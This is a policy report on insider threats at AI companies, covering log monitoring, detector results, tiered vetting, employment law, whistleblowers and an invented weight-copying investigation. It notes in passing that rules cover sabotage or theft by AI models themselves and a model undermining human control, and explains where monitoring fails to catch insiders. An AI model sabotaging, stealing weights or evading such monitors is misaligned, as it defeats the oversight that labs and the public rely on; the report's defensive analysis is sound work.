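Logs deter some people and help identify others, but they don't stop a change from taking effect. They are also useless if a suspect can edit them. RAND recommends hardware that allows new entries to be added to the log but prevents anyone from altering it. It also recommends frequently comparing running software with an approved copy, which can expose unreviewed changes. These measures take little of a researcher's time, though someone has to maintain them and investigate mismatches.

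AI models now write much of the code that engineers review. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies tell regulators how much AI-written code enters their systems without human review. If reviewers face several times as many changes as before, two-person approval may remain a formal requirement while hardly anyone reads what they approve.

### How software flags unusual activity

Monitoring software usually starts by building a profile of each employee's normal activity, such as when they log in, which machines they use and which files they open. It often also compares employees with others in similar jobs. It then scores new activity by how unusual it is, and security staff investigate the highest scores. How high a score must be to prompt an investigation depends on how many alerts the staff can handle.

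*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes software that Google has used since 2018 to look for untrustworthy insiders. It is one of the few such systems with published results from a real company. The software represents each employee by facts such as their role, team and meetings, and each document by who has opened it before. It learns which employees and documents go together, and gives a high score to an access that doesn't fit. Google has very few known untrustworthy insiders to learn from, so the software trains on normal activity and artificial mismatches. It also disregards an odd access if several people in similar jobs do much the same thing, since they probably have a shared business reason.

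To test software that ranks employees by suspicion, 15 Google employees volunteered to act as insiders. They used their own accounts to search for secrets outside their normal work, including secrets about AI research. The software ranked the whole workforce every day. With ten audits a day in a company of more than 100,000 people, it found three or four of the 15. This assumes that analysts would recognise an attacker when they audited one.

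The software achieved its hit rate of 20% to 27% with an extremely low false-alarm rate. Each day, the company would audit fewer than one employee in 10,000. At that rate, a group of 500 people with access to weights would produce about one audit every 20 days. An AI company could instead audit one of those 500 people every day, which would be 20 times as much scrutiny per person and should catch more insiders. However, a small group also gives the software fewer people to compare each engineer with.

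The bigger problem is that the volunteers were looking for things outside their jobs. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade can't detect insiders whose malicious acts look the same as their everyday work, and that Google relies on other defences for those cases. An engineer who handles weights every day and decides to steal them is this kind of insider. Ding partly was too, because his job gave him access to confidential material. Facade was in use throughout the year in which he copied most of his files, but it evidently did not lead Google to him in time.

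*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested a different system on real login records from the Los Alamos laboratory, where testers posing as attackers had used some of the staff accounts. The system flagged 12% of the days on which an attacker was using an account, and about 95% of its alerts were false. A simpler program that mostly counted logins flagged 20% of those days, with the same share of false alerts. The two systems flagged only about 1% and 2% of innocent people's days, respectively, but innocent days were so common that they produced nearly all the alerts. The attackers in this test were outsiders using other people's accounts, and an insider using their own account might be harder to spot.

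In simulations, detectors have done much better. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The 26 kinds of simulated attack included theft of model weights and misuse of privileged access. A full system, with Google's Gemini 4 model reading some of the alerts, found 61% of the attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day. Its detection rate fell to 17% for kinds of attack that Canale had not used to tune it. On the real Los Alamos records, Canale's systems found attackers only once without exceeding ten false alarms a day. The simulated company had only 200 staff, so 5.8 false alarms a day is a heavy load compared with Google's ten audits, although some of the alarms concerned machines rather than people.

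| Test | Data | Hit rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantchelian and colleagues | Real company, volunteer insiders | 20–27% of insiders | Up to 10 a day among over 100,000 staff |
| Ghantasala and colleagues | Real logins, testers using staff accounts | 12–20% of attack days | About 95% of alerts |
| Canale | Simulated company | 61% of attacks, 17% for unfamiliar kinds | 5.8 a day among 200 staff |

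RAND also mentions decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to visit. An alert from a decoy should be strong evidence of wrongdoing, because innocent people would hardly ever trigger it. But many experts consider decoys ineffective, and a careful insider who takes only what their job gives them access to would never set one off.

### Why synthetic data flatters detectors

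Companies rarely share records of their staff's activity, so researchers often test detectors on invented data. The best-known set comes from CERT, the Carnegie Mellon centre that helped study the 49 computer saboteurs. *Chimera* (2025) compared it with a newer simulation in which AI models played the employees of a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution. Five security experts rated the realism of CERT's records at 1.78 out of 5 and the new ones at 4.20.

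Four detectors found 93% to 96% of the malicious activity in CERT's data, and 4% to 12% of their alerts were false. On the more realistic simulation, the same methods found 64% to 95%, and 11% to 33% of their alerts were false. Three of the four flagged all activity, malicious or not, when they were trained on CERT's data and tested on data from the simulation.

Kantchelian and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how CERT generated its normal activity. Random sampling made the simulated employees far more predictable than real ones, who change projects, cover for one another and open unfamiliar files for good reasons. A detector trained only on such predictable activity will flag real employees' legitimate work as suspicious.

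Test sets also tend to contain far too many attacks. In the experiment where detectors flagged everything, 30% of their alerts were correct, so 30% of the records must have been malicious. Suppose a detector finds 74% of the malicious records in such a set and 89% of its alerts are correct, roughly the best result on the simulated technology company. If only one record in 1,000 were malicious, fewer than 2% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

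A single accuracy score can hide how many false alarms a model raises. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten AI models on finding three problem employees in 51 days of simulated company records. Among models with equally accurate final verdicts, some raised about 100 times as many false alarms along the way as others. In one scenario, an attacker tricked an employee over the phone and then used that employee's account. The weaker models detected the attack but wrongly identified the employee as the culprit.

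*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports much better results in the field, where customers judged about 80% of 1,088 alerts to be correct. But the alerts concerned cyberattacks in general, which often leave clearer traces than an employee's misuse of normal access. The figure also doesn't include attacks the software missed. Accuracy was lowest, at 73%, for alerts about the start of an attack, when there was little context and the activity could look like an unusual but innocent login.

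### What AI companies have promised about insiders

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. Signatories promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights from insiders, but did not commit to a specific level of protection.

Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which puts "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3, one of the company's security standards, because defending against them would take more investment than Anthropic had yet made. Delaney and colleagues give people working with a foreign intelligence service as an example. In February, the exclusion covered the kind of insider who could do the most harm, though Anthropic has released much stronger models since then and may have changed its position.

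OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Delaney and colleagues quoted it in April 2026, calls for safeguards that withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". This is a broader aim than Anthropic's. Delaney and colleagues also count Google DeepMind among the developers whose safety frameworks account for insider threats, though the passage they cite is about an AI model undermining human control rather than a rogue employee.

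Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models must protect against insider threats, including sabotage and theft by the models themselves. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. California and New York require developers to describe how they manage the risks of using their models internally and to follow their own plans. According to Delaney and colleagues, neither state sets a minimum standard.

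Outside assessments have been critical, although they mostly concern the industry as a whole. The 2025 International AI Safety Report noted how little the public knew about companies' internal use of their models. In 2026 Banerjee and Aarne called defences against tampering significantly underdeveloped and doubted that market incentives would fix this. *AI Security Priorities* found that the field had yet to adopt systematic security practices. Some of the people who wrote it disclose that they work for companies that sell security testing or monitoring, which gives them a commercial interest in that conclusion.

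Outsiders can't easily check any of these promises, partly because a detailed public description of a company's controls would help an insider plan around them. Delaney and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report confidentially to regulators. The reports would include how many people have each kind of access, how many can use versions of a model with fewer safety filters, how the company monitors them, and how it responded to breaches. The number of people who can copy the weights would be especially informative because it affects the risk so much.

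### Where colleagues still matter

Someone has to judge whether the unusual action behind an alert makes sense. *ADR* (2026) reports on a system that monitors AI agents in a company. Analysts judged 49% of its alerts to be false and 34% to be real problems. The other 17% were correct but harmless, mostly because the company's own security testers had triggered them. Software that monitors human engineers would presumably face the same difficulty, since an attack and an authorised test can look identical in a log.

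AI models can help review alerts, but they shouldn't make the final decision. In Canale's simulation, a model that filtered alerts removed 90% of the false ones but also discarded 31% to 44% of the real attacks passed to it. It did much better when fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to a person.

A teammate of the engineer who triggered an alert is often the person best able to explain it, and may know, for example, that a training run had just crashed. But asking the teammate reveals that the engineer is under suspicion, and a friend may supply an innocent explanation or casually mention the inquiry. The security officer can reduce this risk by asking about the work rather than the person. A question such as "Does restarting a run require this file?" can be asked without naming anyone, and an engineer from a different team may be able to answer it.

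Colleagues' reports can also prompt someone to check logs that nobody would otherwise read. RAND cites a Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. If logs flagged 25% of insiders and colleagues independently reported 10%, the two together would expose about 33%.

Colleagues who approve and review changes can do so without suspecting anyone, as long as they check each change as carefully as if a stranger had made it. Friendship makes this difficult. Two engineers who approve each other's work ten times a day will soon stop reading closely, and a junior engineer may not want to question a famous researcher. If the allegation about Ding's badge is true, a Google employee did him a much more unusual favour than approving a change, by scanning the badge at the office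 while he was in China.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer would spot 60% of malicious changes when reading carefully, but reads only a third of a friend's changes carefully. The reviewer would then catch only 20% of the friend's malicious changes, while the company's records would still show that two people approved everything. The trust that makes a team pleasant to work in would have made the second approval mostly a formality.

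A company could let software choose the second reviewer at random from everyone qualified, so that an insider couldn't pick a friend. But a reviewer from another team may understand the change less well. For the most sensitive changes, it might be worth requiring both a teammate who knows the code and a randomly chosen reviewer from another team. The company could also ask reviewers to write a sentence explaining what the change does, which is hard to do without reading the change.

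There is little evidence that any of these fixes works, but a company could test them quite cheaply. Its security team could occasionally submit a harmless change with an obvious flaw under a consenting engineer's name, then withdraw it before it took effect. After a few dozen attempts, the company would know roughly how often reviewers notice such flaws, and whether they notice fewer when the change seems to come from a friend.

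## Which checks to require at each level of access

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) recommends matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person's access could do, which is how the US government grades its own jobs. A company that vetted and watched all its staff equally would spend most of its effort on people who can't reach a model's weights or training code.

The most detailed plan of this kind is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force. It assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the government's, and the company rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The draft aims to stop the most capable states, and the task force wants companies to be able to reach that level of security by 2028 or 2029.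 *AI Security Priorities* estimates that this would take at least five years, with government help, but that SL3, the lowest of RAND's levels that covers insiders, would take only about a year.

### Four groups of staff

A company starting now could manage with four groups. In this table, each row adds to the rows above it.

| Staff | Before access | During access | Approvals | On leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
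| No sensitive access | Check identity in person; telephone former employers | Teach the short list of acts to report | Manager | Close accounts the same day |
| Can use unreleased models | Check export-control status | Log prompts and outputs; let permission lapse after 90 days | Person responsible for the model's security | Collect devices; review the last month's downloads |
| Can change training | Ask about outside work and ties to foreign governments; interview referees | Send practice messages; review logs occasionally; recertify every year | Second engineer for each change to a main run; reviewer from another team for the most sensitive | Review the last six months' changes |
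| Can copy weights or run the systems that hold them | Interview at length about money, contacts and sources of pressure | Grant access for one task at a time; review logs at random; require notice of foreign travel | Two people for each copy or new permission; an executive as well for copies | End access when the person gives notice; replace keys; review the last year's transfers |

Contractors belong in the row that matches their access. If 50 people can copy the weights or run the systems, reviewing one randomly chosen person's logs each week would cover each person about once a year. The company should not give anyone provisional access to weights before it finishes vetting that person.

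Several companies have already promised part of what the last row requires. They made voluntary commitments to the White House to limit access to weights to people whose jobs require it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores these commitments and credits a company only for limits on the weights themselves, so restricting code and data is not enough.

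Thiergart and colleagues would collect the long disclosure form from everybody. That is probably a mistake, because a file of employees' debts, affairs and foreign relatives would be very useful to a blackmailer. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on about 21.5 million people. A company should question fewer people, ask each of them less, and delete the answers once it has made a decision.

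The review when someone leaves has to cover much more than their last month. A check of Linwei Ding's last month at Google would have found only his December uploads, whereas a check of his last year would also have covered about four months of the main theft. Thiergart and colleagues also want restrictions on what people who had access to weights do after they leave. In California these could be little more than a duty of confidentiality, because the state voids nearly all agreements that stop people joining a competitor. The company can still end someone's access on the day they resign and pay them through their notice period.

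### The evidence for each measure

Martin and Mercer write that many established practices in personnel security have only a limited basis in evidence. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Measure | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts promptly | Employers had left accounts open in 26% of the American sabotage cases | Strong |
| Checking identity in person | North Korean workers passed ordinary checks and video interviews | Strong, but only against false identities |
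| Fewer people, expiring permissions | Arithmetic; little data from real companies | Fairly strong |
| Approval by a second person | Sound logic; nobody has measured how often reviewers catch tampering | Moderate |
| Log reviews, including on leaving | Logs exposed or traced insiders in several AI company cases; Google's software found 20–27% of volunteers | Moderate |
| Short list of reportable acts, with practice | Practice raised reports of malicious messages from 31% to 55% in a trial, but the messages came from strangers | Moderate |
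| Interviews, disclosure forms, notice of travel | Two-thirds of 209 American spies had passed vetting; nobody knows how many spies vetting stopped | Weak |
| Yearly recertification | No comparison of workplaces with and without it | Untested |

Export-control checks are in the program because the law may require them, and logs of prompts and outputs mainly because they help investigators afterwards.

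The program keeps the long interview, although the evidence for it is weak, because it affects only about 50 people and any of them could do enormous harm if recruited or coerced. The interview may also give someone under pressure a chance to ask for help. Delaney and colleagues would let a company cite thorough vetting as evidence that its models are safe from insiders, but they warn that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk, particularly from foreign agents.

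The table leaves out polygraphs, integrity tests and credit checks because they flag too many honest people. The law also restricts several of them.

### What employers may do in the US and California

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from asking staff or applicants to take a lie detector test. An exception covers investigations of a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage. The employer must reasonably suspect the employee, who must have had access to the missing property, and must explain the grounds in writing beforehand. Even then, the employer can't dismiss someone solely for failing or refusing the test. California employers can't demand a test at all. A lab could therefore invite a suspect to take a polygraph about a stolen file, but it couldn't screen its engineers with one. (Federal agencies may test the staff of some defence and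 intelligence contractors, which could affect labs that do classified work.)

Criminal records are easier to check. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer who buys a background report needs the person's written permission, and must show them the report before rejecting them because of it. California employers generally can't ask about convictions until they make a conditional offer, and must then consider how the offence relates to the job. They generally can't use an arrest that didn't lead to a conviction, although they may ask about a charge awaiting trial. A lab therefore can't simply copy the government's continuous vetting, which sends an alert when police arrest someone.

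California also bars most employers from using credit reports. An exception for jobs with access to trade secrets probably covers handling weights, but debt is too weak a sign of untrustworthiness to make the exception worth using.

The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act is a bigger obstacle to vetting. An employer who hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must tell that person the nature and scope of the inquiry, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, who co-founded an organisation that counters economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the applicant. Just Security, which quotes his testimony, suggests that Congress override the procedural rules for a defined set of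 sensitive AI jobs.

The complaint is reasonable where the assessment relies on secret sources. But applicants who receive a copy of the report can correct mistakes in it, and even the government's trained clearance officials make a fair number of mistakes. The act already exempts reports that an employer orders because it suspects misconduct, so it hampers screening much more than it hampers investigations.

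Medical questions are harder to justify. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids them before a job offer. After making an offer, an employer can ask them as long as it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. Once people have started work, it needs a job-related reason to ask. A lab would struggle to defend requiring yearly psychological assessments like those some nuclear workers undergo. California also protects most employees who use cannabis off duty, which limits drug testing.

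Employers have much more freedom to monitor their own computers. Federal law generally allows this when staff have agreed, though labour law forbids using it to spy on people organising over pay or conditions. California requires larger companies to tell staff what data they collect and why, and to provide a copy on request. So a lab that has given notice can log every file an engineer opens on a company laptop. California also forbids recording a confidential conversation unless everyone taking part consents.

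### Citizenship and national origin

Two federal laws limit what a company can do about employees' foreign ties. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers to prefer or reject people because of their citizenship status. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents, except where a law or government contract requires citizenship.

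In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had favoured temporary visa holders over American workers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to pay $3.2M to settle DOJ worker discrimination case*. The department alleged that OpenAI left certain jobs off its public website, required applications by post and advertised on late-night radio. Fewer than ten positions were at issue, and OpenAI said it disagreed with the findings. A lab that rejected foreign-born applicants as security risks could also face a discrimination claim, although this case did not concern security vetting.

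However, export rules sometimes require a lab to know an employee's nationality, because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and blocked its own foreign staff from accessing them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but Just Security notes that the department could impose them on another model from any lab.

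A company can reconcile these rules by screening people based on what they do. US arms export rules offer a model. For certain transfers, they don't bar someone on nationality alone, and employers instead screen for regular travel to particular countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents, and business ties there. A lab should ask US-born employees the same questions, since they may also have foreign ties, such as a consulting contract in Riyadh. It should also keep export checks separate from hiring decisions. Some cases will still need a licence, and Chinese nationals have no exception comparable to the one for nationals of partner countries.

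The government may be able to help. A June 2026 national security memorandum gave agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies, including on vetting, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive intelligence and send the lab only a recommendation about access. That would solve Lyons's problem, but an engineer the government recommended against might never learn why. A lab that accepts such recommendations should at least press for an independent review.

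### Britain and the European Union

British law protects foreign staff more directly. The Equality Act forbids discrimination based on nationality as well as ethnic or national origin, with an exception for proportionate steps to safeguard national security. It also bars most health questions before a job offer. Employers can get a basic criminal-record check for any job, but fuller checks only for listed kinds of work. No statute specifically bans polygraphs at work, though routine testing would be hard to justify under data protection law.

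In the EU, private employers can handle criminal records only where EU or national law allows it. They usually can't rely on an employee's consent to justify collecting personal data, because employees aren't really free to refuse. In Germany, a company with a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor staff. The EU's AI Act bans most AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, which would rule out many AI lie detectors. A lab with offices in London, Paris and San Francisco could use the same access limits in all three, but it would need different forms and notices for vetting and monitoring.

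### A report of odd file copying

In an invented case, a researcher tells the security office that a teammate has copied saved versions of an unreleased model to a machine their team doesn't normally use. She noticed the folder by chance. She likes him and thinks he probably had a reason.

The security officer asks which folder and machine were involved, when she saw it, and how sure she is. He tells her that only the people handling the case will know her name, and that she will hear from him by Friday. He also asks her not to question her teammate or look for more evidence, since either could warn a thief or start a rumour about an innocent man.

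Four people handle the case: the security officer, an engineer from another team who understands the storage system, someone from human resources and an employment lawyer. Before looking at any evidence, they write down what would clear the teammate, which is a work reason that the records support and no sign that the files left the company.

They then check the logs of everyone who used the machine that month. By early afternoon they have found three copies, about 600 gigabytes in total, that match no approved task. They see no transfer out of the company's network. Someone could be preparing a theft, but an impatient engineer could just as easily have made the copies.

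Because the files are weights, the group doesn't wait to find out which before it saves the logs, isolates the machine and pauses the engineer's access to weights. The human resources officer tells him in private that the company can't match three copies to a task, that it pauses access for everyone in this position, and that his pay and shares are unaffected. He spends the next two days on other work. He may wonder who reported him, but the company also reviews logs at random, so he can't be sure anybody did.

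On Wednesday the security officer asks him what the copies were for. He says that his tests kept crashing on the approved machine and he had a deadline. Ding and Robert Hanssen also had plausible explanations, so the group checks this one. The engineer from the other team finds crash reports at the times he gave, and test results on the unapproved machine. The group also goes through his transfers back to the day he first got access and finds nothing else. Google did this with Ding only after he had resigned.

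On Thursday an official who had no part in the inquiry decides that the employee broke a rule but stole nothing. The company deletes the copies, restores his access and repairs the approved machine. The employee can read the written decision and correct it. The security officer tells the researcher that the company has investigated and closed her report and that she was right to speak up, but doesn't tell her what the company found.

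If the logs had shown the files going to an outside account, the company should have immediately cut off all his access, including to the building, and called its lawyers and the FBI before anyone spoke to him.

Pauses like this disrupt little work. If colleagues wrongly suspected 40 of 2,000 people in a year, and the company paused each one's access for three days, the pauses would interrupt 120 of roughly 460,000 working days.

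### Whistleblowers

A definition of an untrustworthy insider should take into account what an employee disclosed and to whom. Otherwise it would include someone who tells a regulator that the company skipped a safety test, because that person also uses inside knowledge in a way that may damage the company. A memo about the skipped test may be evidence of wrongdoing, and a regulator has a good claim to see it. Model weights are hardly ever needed to prove misconduct, and posting them online makes them available to any criminal or foreign government.

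The law similarly distinguishes reporting a concern from publishing weights. California protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, either to a public agency or to someone at the company with the power to investigate it. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, adds protection for staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents and report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send them monthly updates. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. None of these laws protects someone who publishes weights because they think the public should have them.

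The EU's whistleblowing directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel for reporting breaches in the areas it covers. Companies must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. British law protects workers who disclose wrongdoing in the public interest, including to the press in limited circumstances.

An engineer who gives a reporter a safety memo may have broken a confidentiality agreement and may have no whistleblower protection in California. But the engineer isn't much like a spy, and the company's lawyers can handle the leak without the methods meant for people who steal model weights.

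The same tools can find both kinds of people. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes a version that can search OpenAI's internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The security team reportedly gives it news articles that reveal internal matters, and it suggests who the source might have been. The account comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the system has caught anyone. Staff who believe such a system exists may hesitate to put a safety concern in writing, even to a colleague.

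A company can do several things to stop its insider program from being used against dissent:

- Open a case only for a specific act on the published list, never for an opinion about AI risk or the company's leaders.
- Have separate people run the channel for safety complaints, and keep its records where the security office can't search them.
- Require approval from an outside lawyer before searching anyone's messages for contact with regulators or journalists.
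- Get an independent review before restricting anyone who has recently raised a safety concern.
- Punish reports that someone knew to be false, but not honest mistakes.

The independent review also protects the company. California courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected complaints, unless the employer shows a legitimate reason. A thief could file a complaint for protection, so the review has to be quick. If the logs show weights going to a private server, the reviewer can approve the restriction within the hour, whatever the person has said about safety.

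### Executives and security staff

An engineer who distrusts the head of security has no obvious person to tell, because the head of security may control the reporting channel, the logs and the investigators. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow while working at the FBI, could search the bureau's files to see whether anyone suspected him.

Executives pose a related problem, because they can order others to make exceptions. A chief executive who asks for a copy of the weights for a demonstration may well get one without a second approval. Colleagues who report executives also risk their careers and are less likely to be believed.

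A company should first limit executives' access to what their work requires. Few chief executives need to read the weights, and one who can't copy them alone is also less useful to a blackmailer. Executives who approve copies should go through the same vetting as the engineers who make them. In an emergency, an executive might be able to override a control, but the system should then automatically notify a board member.

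Reports about executives or security staff should go to a board committee with its own outside lawyers and investigators. Under a similar rule in California's frontier AI law, large developers must share reports from their internal channel with officers and directors every quarter, but not with an officer or director accused in the report. The committee should include at least one person who does not owe their job or wealth to the chief executive, which may be hard to arrange at a company run by its founders.

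Security staff can't investigate themselves. A separate team should keep a copy of the logs that security administrators can't alter, and an outside firm should review the administrators' activity. The two-person rule should cover administrators without exception, since they can grant themselves permissions that everyone else has to request.

The same committee should hear complaints about weak security. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that some OpenAI employees had raised concerns about the company's security practices since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. When OpenAI disclosed the recorder in its conference room, some former employees said they weren't surprised, though former employees may have their own grievances. A committee that had received such warnings over several years could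 have asked what the company had done about them.

### Objections

AI Security Priorities warns that good researchers may go elsewhere if a lab asks about their money and foreign friends. No study shows how many would refuse. The program limits this risk by reserving the long interview for about 50 people and asking most staff for little more than proof of identity. A lab could estimate how many candidates it would still lose by trying the interview with a few first and asking those who withdraw why. If many good candidates withdraw because of the interview, the lab should drop it before anything else in the table.

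Suspicion of foreign-born researchers is a more serious problem. According to figures cited by Just Security, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, argues that excluding people by nationality would shrink American research and speed up China's efforts to do without it. The program doesn't exclude anyone because of nationality, but questions about foreign governments will still fall mostly on people with family abroad, and a nervous interviewer may treat honest answers as admissions. The company should record how often it refuses access to foreign-born staff and to other staff, and have someone outside the security office examine any large difference.

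Researchers may also complain about the delays. Suppose 300 people can change training, each proposes two changes a week to a main run, and a second engineer needs 15 minutes to review each change. The reviews would take 150 hours a week, or the time of nearly four full-time engineers. Most software teams already review code, so the added work should be less than this. Waiting for a reviewer would probably delay researchers more than the review itself, and a lab would need reviewers on call at night.

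The hardest objection to answer is that the program could damage trust. Martin and Mercer point out that high trust benefits an organisation in ways well beyond reducing insider risk, and people who feel watched may stop helping the security office. Reviewing logs at random should help preserve trust, and a short list of forbidden acts gives colleagues little reason to watch each other's private lives. But nobody has measured how such a program affects trust at an AI company. If staff come to resent the reporting duty, the company could make it voluntary and lose fairly little, since coworkers report so rarely.

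Even if all four objections are right, a lab should close old accounts, check identities in person, cut the number of people who can copy weights, make permissions expire, and require two people to approve every copy and every change to a main training run. The approvals will take some time, but none of these measures requires anyone to answer personal questions or judge a colleague's character.
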